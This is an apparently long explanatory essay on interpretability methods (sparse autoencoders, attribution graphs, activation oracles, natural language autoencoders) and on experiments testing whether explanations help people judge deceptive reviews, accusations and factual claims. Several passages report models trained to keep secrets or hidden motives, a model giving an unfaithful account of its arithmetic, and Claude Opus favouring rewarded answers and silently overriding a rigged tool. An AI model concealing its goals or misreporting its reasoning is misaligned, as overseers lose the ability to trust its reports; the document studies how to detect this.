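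The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues instead that flaws in the design of that image model, made worse by weak tools, caused most of the confusion. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in large language models too. His essay is informal and presents this as a working hypothesis, but if he is right, researchers could skip the next step and study neurons directly.

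### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, called features. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these networks to discover unknown concepts, describes a common version that adds a penalty to the reconstruction error. If x is the activation, dⱼ the direction of feature j and zⱼ its strength, training minimises

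‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|, where x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. The number of features, M, can be larger than the number of values in the activation.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and three concepts have these (invented) directions:

- A date: (1, 0)
- A French word: (0, 1)
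- A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9: (0.6, 0.8)

The first neuron is active for dates and for these sums, so its value alone doesn't show which is present. The activation (3, 4) could be a date of strength 3 plus a French word of strength 4, or the sum feature alone at strength 5. Both reconstruct the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the description with one feature. This method assumes that the model uses the simplest description, which may not be true.

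### Labels and their scores

Features come without labels. To label one, the procedure in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten documents that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten that do not. The language model then describes what distinguishes the first ten.

Researchers score a label by giving it to a model and testing whether the model can predict where the feature is active. In detection scoring, the model predicts whether anything in a sentence activates the feature. In fuzzing scoring, it judges only certain highlighted words. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 100 examples for each test, half of which activated the feature. Labelling 540 features cost about $5, and scoring the labels cost $45.

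A label can fit its examples and still be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that sets out the method of the addition study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 followed it in the example texts. A true "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active for 7 + 8. They could correct such mistakes because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but few other concepts can be tested so completely. A detection score might well not have revealed the mistake, since randomly chosen texts seldom contain 7 + 8. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also consider labels inferred from examples superficial. In *SAEVerbalizer*, they trained a model to write a label from the feature's direction instead, and it worked on features it had not seen in training.

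### Tracing 36 + 59

To find out how features combine, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the neuron layers' outputs from their inputs, again using few active features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Substituting them for the neurons produces a replacement model that researchers can interpret more easily.

The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the team adds error nodes, which make up the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. Features then influence one another by simple addition:

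edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and w is the weight of its connection to feature t. If s has an activity of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t. The contributions to t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if this total passes a threshold. An attribution graph shows every contribution, from the tokens of the prompt to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team keeps only the nodes with the most influence, counting indirect routes with the same matrix sum that CAGE uses for tokens. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

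The graph for 36 + 59 has two main kinds of path:

- Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- Features for the last digits activate the "6 + 9" feature, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

The paths meet in features for 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. No 1 is carried along the way.

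The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model by suppressing features. They set each feature to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger change than switching it off. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer should have been 92 by the same logic, but it was 91. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence about what happens within each.

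In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the "6 + 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

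The model's account was "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for that conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. Its account is plausible but unfaithful. It is also a valid proof that the answer is 95, so it helps someone check the sum more than the graph does. The graph is more useful for predicting which other sums the model might get wrong.

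### How much a graph captures

The features reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for a smaller 18-layer model. Yet the smaller model's replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was demanding, because errors build up from layer to layer and the team had left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Error nodes correct a graph's output, but nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

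Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap in the explanation. In one example, the model was asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, and it chose B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, which is what a reader would want explained.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more broadly, comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The two correlated at 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

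Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model did. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, and more to verify it. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a chain of thought can run to thousands. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the company's tools for open-weight models, with a public viewer, but users still have to interpret and verify the graphs themselves.

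### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods have a language model describe the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them, such as whether the text that produced them was positive. The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

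The team tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, on models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent. The oracles' answers to open questions are less dependable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study in which about half of such answers were too generic to check.

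A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method that uses no questions. One model turns an activation h into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², small. After training, the descriptions preserved 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. At 70 per cent, the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the second model always guessed the average activation.

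This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the team first trained the models on summaries written by Claude. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so the models were probably not relying on a hidden code. The team tested the descriptions' content in three ways.

The researchers first used tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

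They also compared the descriptions with the model's input text. Many claims were false, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most in an explanation, cannot be checked against the text.

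In the most direct test of those claims, the team edited a description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written couplet changed the rhyme about half the time, but the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment largely avoids this objection. Opus was asked for an odd number but told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. However, the tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear when the team used the public version of the model.

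Researchers can also use one method to check another. In another arithmetic problem, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and had then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model processed the problem. This explanation would be useful to a user who had been told that the answer came from the tool.

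Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so the team considers it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that needs less computation and reads out the concepts at a given layer as single words.

### Who uses these explanations

The main users of these explanations so far are researchers who audit models. In one audit, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated investigators found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions. Without them, they found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from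 ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words and tracing its causes.

Experiments in which ordinary readers use such explanations to judge an output are hard to find. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that comes closer to everyday systems, though it is still for analysts. It shows which passages activate a feature in a news article classifier, such as one for sports statistics, and how the classifier's predictions and errors vary with that feature. Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Descriptions in sentences remove that obstacle, but readers who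 cannot inspect the activations can check these descriptions no better than they can check a chatbot's account of itself.

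## Whether highlighted words help people spot deceptive reviews

Highlighted words are much easier to read than an attribution graph, and researchers have measured whether they help ordinary readers spot deceptive reviews. Several of the experiments use the same hotel reviews. Ott and colleagues collected 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, then paid crowdworkers to invent 800 more by imagining a stay. Researchers therefore know which reviews are invented. People without help do no better than chance at telling the invented reviews from the genuine ones.

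Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on 80 per cent of these reviews, and it labelled about 87 per cent of the remaining 320 correctly. The classifier was linear, like the surrogates that LIME fits. It adds up a constant and a fixed weight for each word in the review, then labels the review "genuine" or "deceptive" depending on which side of zero the total falls. The weights are almost the whole model, so an explanation that shows the heaviest ones is faithful, though incomplete, and if it fails to help readers, the reason must be something other than unfaithfulness.

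Lai and Tan recruited 80 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the display. Each person practised on three reviews and then judged 20, which gave 1,600 judgements per version, or five for each review. Participants earned 5 cents a review and another 2 cents for each correct answer.

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in blue, using darker shades for larger weights. It did not show which label a word pointed to, because that would have hinted at the answer. Other participants saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one invented.

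| What participants saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The classifier alone) | 87% |

Explanations without the label helped only slightly. The improvement was statistically significant for highlighted words but not for similar reviews, which also took participants the longest to work through. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from highlighting might not have appeared without the practice reviews. One of these was an invented review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for "My's" and "I's" from then on.

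### Random highlights and stated accuracy

The heatmap raised accuracy by more than 10 points when it came with the label. To test whether the particular words mattered, Lai and Tan showed another group the label with the same number of words highlighted at random. They measured how often participants' answers matched the label, which they call trust, referred to here as reliance. Reliance was 78.7 per cent with the real heatmap and 73.4 per cent with the random one, both significantly higher than with the label alone.

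Lai and Tan take the difference of 5.3 points as evidence that people got useful information from the weights. Sensible-looking words may also just be more persuasive than random ones. The accuracy figures imply that people who saw only the label followed it at most about 66 per cent of the time, so random highlights raised reliance more than half as much as the real heatmap did.

A small survey also found that people often accept random highlights. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a positive or negative label from a classifier. In five reviews they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other five they highlighted random words. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported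 the label. They accepted the gradient-based highlights 80 per cent of the time and the random ones 52 per cent of the time. Some may have been agreeing with the label, which was usually correct, without considering the words.

Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some groups, falsely, that the classifier was 70, 60 or 50 per cent accurate. Reliance fell only a little as the stated figure fell, and participants who read "50%" still did significantly better than those who saw the label with no accuracy figure, even though 50 per cent accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance. Many participants had evidently taken the percentage as a reason to trust the classifier, because when the researchers added that 50 per cent meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance dropped by about 10 points, to roughly the level for the label alone.

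### How much of the gain was deference

The published figures are enough to work out how well people distinguished correct labels from wrong ones. Let a be the share of correct labels that participants followed and b the share of wrong labels that they followed. With the heatmap, reliance was

0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

A participant is right after following a correct label or rejecting a wrong one, so accuracy was

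0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.13(2b − 1) = 0.062, so b is about 0.74 and a is about 0.79. People therefore followed about 79 per cent of correct labels and 74 per cent of wrong ones.

Lai and Tan's own comparison fits this estimate. Participants followed correct labels more often than wrong ones in all five versions that included a label, but the difference was statistically significant only in the version that stated the true accuracy and the one with random highlights, not in the one with the real heatmap. Only about 210 of the 1,600 judgements in each group concerned wrong labels, so a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

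Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from deference. Suppose participants had followed 78.7 per cent of labels whether or not the labels were correct. Their accuracy would have been

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

This is 20.1 points above the unaided group. The actual improvement was 21.4 points, leaving 1.3 points that could come from participants telling good labels from bad ones. Participants who called the hints useful also scored higher, which is consistent with the improvement coming from following the classifier.

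The reliance figure overstates the classifier's influence. Someone who guessed would agree with the classifier about half the time by chance, and participants gave only one answer per review, so nobody knows how often the label changed their minds. Neither problem affects the estimate of how well participants told correct labels from wrong ones.

Anyone who accepted every label in this experiment would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Participants with the heatmap were right 72.5 per cent of the time, because they lost 17.9 percentage points by rejecting correct labels and gained only 3.4 by rejecting wrong ones. Although they relied on the classifier too little overall, they still accepted about three-quarters of its errors. Their accuracy on the reviews it got wrong was only 26 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

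The strategy works only while the classifier is good. If people followed labels at the same rates from a classifier that was 60 per cent accurate, their own accuracy would be

0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.58

and the heatmap would do little to warn them. Lai and Tan concluded that people "can somewhat" tell when the machine is right. The consistent direction of the differences across all five versions supports this, but nothing in the results suggests that the real heatmap improved the ability.

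Lai and Tan also prefer the heatmap to a statement of accuracy because it produces similar results while putting less pressure on readers and leaving them more control over the decision. But a truthful statement gives readers a reason they can evaluate for deferring to the classifier. Readers shown the heatmap deferred almost as much without learning how accurate the classifier was.

### Why "Chicago" signals an invented review

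The highlights did so little for people's own judgement partly because some of the words aren't obviously evidence of deception, such as "Chicago", which is strongly associated with invented reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention specific places. Highlighting "Chicago" doesn't convey this, and a reader might reasonably think that naming the city makes a review more credible.

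They therefore tested tutorials that people completed before judging any reviews. One was a list of guidelines the team had taken from research papers. According to the list, invented reviews contain more verbs, superlatives, emotional words and references to things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Genuine reviews contain more concrete detail, especially about space, in words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location".

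The other tutorials used ten training reviews. Participants guessed whether each was genuine, then saw the answer, the classifier's label and the ten heaviest words, in green for genuine and red for deceptive. The team chose the reviews in three ways. One was random. Another, SP-LIME, comes from the inventors of LIME and looks for the set S of ten reviews that covers the most important words, by maximising

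Σⱼ cⱼ(S) · Iⱼ, where Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

Wᵢⱼ is the importance of word j in review i, and cⱼ(S) is 1 if word j is highlighted in at least one of the ten reviews and 0 otherwise. The team designed the third method using research on learning. It counts a word only if it appears in two reviews at least three places apart, so that learners see it again after a gap.

In a preliminary study with 16 engineering students, the 12 who saw examples often memorised words without understanding them. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words counted as evidence, and they made up reasons to help remember them.

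The main experiment had 480 participants, 80 for each tutorial and 80 with no training. Participants were about 60 per cent accurate after any of the tutorials, without further help. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples led to significantly better accuracy than no training. No tutorial did significantly better than another, so the two more elaborate ways of choosing examples had no measurable benefit. About 74 per cent of participants still found the tutorials useful, rising to 90 per cent for a combination of guidelines and examples.

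This improvement is modest, but it came from participants' own reading, since they had no label to defer to.

### Coloured highlights as a hidden label

In a further experiment, another 480 people all completed the combined tutorial and then received different amounts of live help. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly raise accuracy compared with no help. Highlights in red and green raised it to about 70 per cent. People scored highest when they also saw the label, the guidelines and a statement of accuracy, but not significantly higher than with the red and green highlights alone.

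Lai and colleagues see this as a success for training, because people shown highlights did as well as people shown the classifier's label, and so kept more control over their decisions. But red and green highlights nearly reveal the label. In their example review, seven of the ten highlighted words are red, including "Chicago", "I" and "my". A reader who counts colours will answer "deceptive", as the classifier did, without knowing why any of the words matter. A linear classifier computes a label by adding up the words' weights, so counting colours roughly repeats its calculation. The experiment did not separate people who counted colours from people who applied what they had learned.

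The one sign of better judgement was that participants who saw a label followed correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones. But everyone in this experiment had completed the tutorial, so the result doesn't show whether the training was responsible.

The team also found that 26 of the 320 participants with coloured highlights, or 8.1 per cent, beat the classifier on their 20 reviews. They took this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone. But with only 20 reviews per test, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the classifier's, would by luck beat a classifier that is right 86 per cent of the time on about 7 per cent of tests. The average participant still scored well below the classifier.

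### A more accurate model with less useful explanations

Lai and colleagues next compared two classifiers. The linear one was 86.3 per cent accurate on the test reviews, and a version of BERT trained for the task was 90.9 per cent accurate. Participants judged the test reviews with some words highlighted but no labels shown. For the linear classifier, the highlights showed its weights, and for BERT they showed either attention weights or LIME scores. Half of the 480 participants first completed a tutorial based on the same kind of highlights.

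People were most accurate with the linear classifier's highlights, reaching about 70 per cent after training. Highlights based on LIME scores for BERT came next, and those based on attention weights came last. Training improved accuracy with all three. All these differences were significant. The choice of highlights explained 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and training explained 5 per cent.

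The result for attention is partly due to how the highlights were displayed. Attention weights have no sign, so the highlights were all one colour, which had not helped in the previous experiment either. LIME scores have signs, so comparing them with the linear weights is fairer. The difference is likely because a linear classifier gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so a reader who learns the cue once can use it again. In BERT, a word's effect depends on its context, and the team cites its own earlier work, in which deep models were less consistent about which words were important. LIME's scores also only approximate BERT's behaviour near one text, while the linear weights are the ones the classifier uses to make its prediction.

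A more accurate model may therefore be worse for teaching people. If readers simply defer to the model, BERT's label would serve them better. The study did not test this, because it withheld the labels during the test.

### Other cities and other lies

The cues were useful because they came from the same collection as the reviews Lai and colleagues tested people on. They note that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel could be a specific comparison, which would suggest a real traveller. They add that people who understand why a cue works might correct the classifier in such cases, but their experiments did not test this.

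Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a similar linear model on the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them invented. Its F1 score was 0.88 on Chicago reviews it had not seen in training and 0.70 on the other cities. In a model trained on those other cities, the city names were among the strongest signs that a review was invented. So invented reviews of the other cities also tended to name the city, but the word "Chicago" did not help identify them.

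Even this test uses the same kind of fake review, written for a small payment by crowdworkers with no stake in the hotel. A hotel owner writing a fake review might describe the real location and bathrooms. Lai and Tan note that a dishonest reviewer could also copy a genuine review word for word, which would be undetectable from the text. They advise taking the high machine accuracy "with a grain of salt" outside this setting.

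Cues for deception may not carry over from one collection of texts to another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested commonly reported linguistic cues on a collection called DEFABEL and found negligible correlations with deception. In several other English collections, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but the cues differed between collections. Models that did well on established collections performed near chance on DEFABEL. If this is typical, a tutorial on the cues in one collection could make people more confident about other texts without making them more accurate.

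### Explaining the cues with language models

In 2020, the students complained that nobody told them why a word mattered. To supply such reasons, Qu and colleagues took the 30 words that most consistently predicted either label and used four language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to suggest writing habits that might explain them. The suggestions included that invented reviews overemphasise luxury and that genuine ones mention prices and booking sites.

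Such reasons can sound plausible even when they are false, so the team tested whether they improved predictions. Each model classified the Chicago reviews with and without the proposed patterns in its prompt. The patterns raised accuracy for all four models by 2 to 5 percentage points, to between 60 and 70 per cent, still far below the simple linear classifier. When Haiku proposed patterns from its general knowledge alone, without the list of words, using them lowered its accuracy from 67 to 60 per cent, so reasonable-sounding beliefs about how liars write can make predictions worse.

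The team also scored every review on each pattern and used the scores to classify the reviews from other cities. They report that the patterns transferred better than single words, which is true by F1 score (0.75 against 0.70) but not by accuracy (72 per cent against 74). Combining patterns and words raised accuracy to 78 per cent, which is better evidence that the patterns help.

The results for people are encouraging but less detailed. Qu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Qu, Arguello and Wang with 220 crowdworkers. Participants who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting invented reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only predictive words. This supports Lai and colleagues' suggestion that explanations should cover why a feature matters. But the patterns are hypotheses about the reviews, and Qu and colleagues don't present them as faithful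 accounts of the classifier.

In a follow-up laboratory study, eight people judged reviews with labels and highlighted words, then with a pattern attached to each word. The words alone confused all eight, and several invented explanations for them. With the patterns, they began to reason about how the reviews were written. Seven accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about deception and rejected the others. Qu and colleagues describe this as calibrated trust, but people's own ideas are a poor standard for a task in which they do no better than chance. The interviews show that participants thought more carefully, but not that they accepted the right patterns. Persuasive explanations can also do harm. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately misleading explanations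 were more persuasive than honest ones.

### When the verdict accuses someone of lying

People may defer to AI less when the text is a personal story. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 373 people judged accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, some of which were largely true but contained lies. Each account came with a score from a fictitious AI, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The AI was right 89 per cent of the time for half the participants and 54 per cent of the time for the other half. The scores showed the AI's confidence but came with no explanation, so the study tests only how people respond to a verdict.

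The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. Chance is 0.5. The accurate AI alone reached 0.90, but people who had seen its scores reached only 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people reached 0.57, not significantly different from the 0.54 for the AI alone. People did better with the more accurate AI, as in the review experiments, but they did not do significantly better than either AI alone.

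Participants were more reluctant to accept the AI's judgment when it labeled an account a lie. On average, they rated those accounts 19 points more truthful than the AI did, but rated the accounts it labeled true only 5 points less truthful. They disagreed most when the AI was most confident that an account was a lie. Loconte and colleagues connect this to people's tendency to assume honesty and to the negative social consequences of calling someone a liar.

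Confidence itself may not have put people off, because a general belief that most people are honest, combined with partial attention to the AI, could produce much the same pattern. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account +20, for example, would be 25 points from a mild accusation of −5 and 65 points from a strong one of −45, but never more than 30 points from the AI's rating of an account it judged true. Loconte and colleagues also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a strong accusation was no more likely to be right than a mild one.

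Judging scam messages is closer to the decisions people face every day, but there is little evidence on whether explanations help. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports two user studies. In one, participants tried to recognise scams without the system. In the other, people used it on several conversations and gave their opinions. The researchers call the second study exploratory feedback, not a controlled evaluation. Measuring the effect of the explanations would require a group that saw the system's verdicts without explanations, and enough wrong verdicts to test whether people noticed the errors.

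## Judging whether a claim is true with a machine-written explanation

A reader who doubts a factual claim can usually check it, either by reading sources or by asking a chatbot for a verdict and its reasons. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. One of the true claims was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it.

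The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked for each claim. A third saw the claims with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two texts by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 had the same ten passages when it wrote each text. The single explanations included a verdict, which was correct for 78 per cent of the claims. Without the passages, it would have been correct for only 59.5 per cent.

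People were 59 per cent accurate without help, 73 per cent with the passages and 74 per cent with the explanation. Those who read the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, while those who read the passages took 2.53. On average, the explanation saved more than half the time compared with the passages without reducing accuracy, but this average combines two very different results.

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
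|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims most accurately when the explanation was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 35 per cent, lower than that of people who had no help. Since each claim was either true or false, this means they followed the wrong verdict 65 per cent of the time. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed anything odd about the wrong ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

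People who read the explanation could still tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. They followed 87 per cent of the right verdicts and 65 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. In the hotel review experiment with highlighted words, the gap was only about 5 points. But people who read only the passages did better than those who read the explanation. Their answers matched GPT-3.5's verdicts, which they never saw, on 79 per cent of the claims it got right and 46 per cent of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. Each participant saw only about four claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so these figures are rough.

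People without help also did worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, scoring 49 per cent on them and 61 per cent on the rest. This made the model's errors harder for people to correct.

When participants did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41 per cent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labelled this false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation was "actually agreeing with the claim". When participants overruled a correct explanation, they mostly relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One remembered a tour of Alcatraz and wrongly accepted a claim about a music room there.

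### What a more accurate model would change

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer factual mistakes. If a model's verdicts are right for a share p of claims, and people respond to right and wrong explanations as they did in this experiment, their accuracy is

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

This gives 76 per cent at p = 0.78, close to the 74 per cent that Si and colleagues measured, and 84 per cent at p = 0.95. The results for every 1,000 claims would be as follows.

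| | Model right 78% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 220 | 50 |
| Wrong verdicts that people accept | 143 | 33 |
| Right verdicts that people reject | 101 | 124 |
| Human accuracy | 76% | 84% |
| Chance that a person catches a wrong verdict | 35% | 35% |

The better model would leave people with far fewer false beliefs, but they would still be wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where the model was wrong. Most of their mistakes would now come from rejecting correct verdicts, and they would be 11 percentage points less accurate than someone who accepted every verdict. Even with GPT-3.5, accepting every verdict would have been 78 per cent accurate, slightly better than people did with the explanation.

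By the same calculation, if the rates in the experiment held, explanations would lead to higher average accuracy than passages for any model that is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, people would judge 84 per cent of claims correctly using explanations and 78 per cent using passages. Passages would still be better for the claims that the model got wrong, but these would be so few that passages would be the better choice overall only if a mistake on one of them did more than about eight times as much harm as any other mistake. That is unlikely for someone settling a bet, but quite possible for someone checking the dose of a medicine, if the claims that the model gets wrong are the dangerous ones to misjudge.

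The rates would probably change with a better model. People who find that a model is nearly always right may check it less, and its remaining errors may not come with the contradictions that revealed GPT-3.5's errors. Both would lower the 35 per cent. A better model might also indicate uncertainty more clearly, which would raise it.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues hoped that showing arguments for both sides would make people think before accepting a verdict. This did reduce overreliance, significantly raising accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent on claims where the single explanation was wrong. But accuracy fell significantly, from 87 to 73 per cent, on claims where it was right. Because GPT-3.5 was usually right, the loss outweighs the gain, and the rates of 56 and 73 per cent imply an overall accuracy of about 69 per cent. Arguments for both sides did not do significantly better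 than the passages on either set of claims.

A model can produce a convincing argument for a false statement. One claim gave the baseball manager Joe Torre's number of wins correctly but wrongly ranked him third in history. The text supporting the claim repeated this ranking, and the text against it ranked him fifth. Nothing in either text showed which was right, and some participants chose the wrong one. In about 42 per cent of their written reasons, participants said they had compared how strong the two arguments seemed.

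In another 27 per cent, both texts had pointed to the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes called a claim true even when instructed to argue that it was false, and readers could infer that it had little case to make. This helped people, but only because the model had failed to do as instructed. They would not get this clue from a model that can argue fluently for any position.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction in overreliance came from the opposing argument, because the pair of texts also omitted the verdict that the single explanation gave. People who read the pair therefore had no verdict to defer to.

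Later designs let people question the two sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued in front of a human judge over whether a claim was true, citing reference sources. Other judges questioned a single GPT-4o consultant, which argued for an assigned position whether or not it was correct. GPT-3.5's single explanations, by contrast, argued for the answer the model itself had reached. Debate helped judges assess the claims, but it could beat such a consultant and still do worse than a single explanation from an accurate model.

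In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a difference between human and machine judges. Researchers often test debate with a weaker model in place of a human judge because it is cheaper. If the difference holds generally, these tests may underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Links to sources

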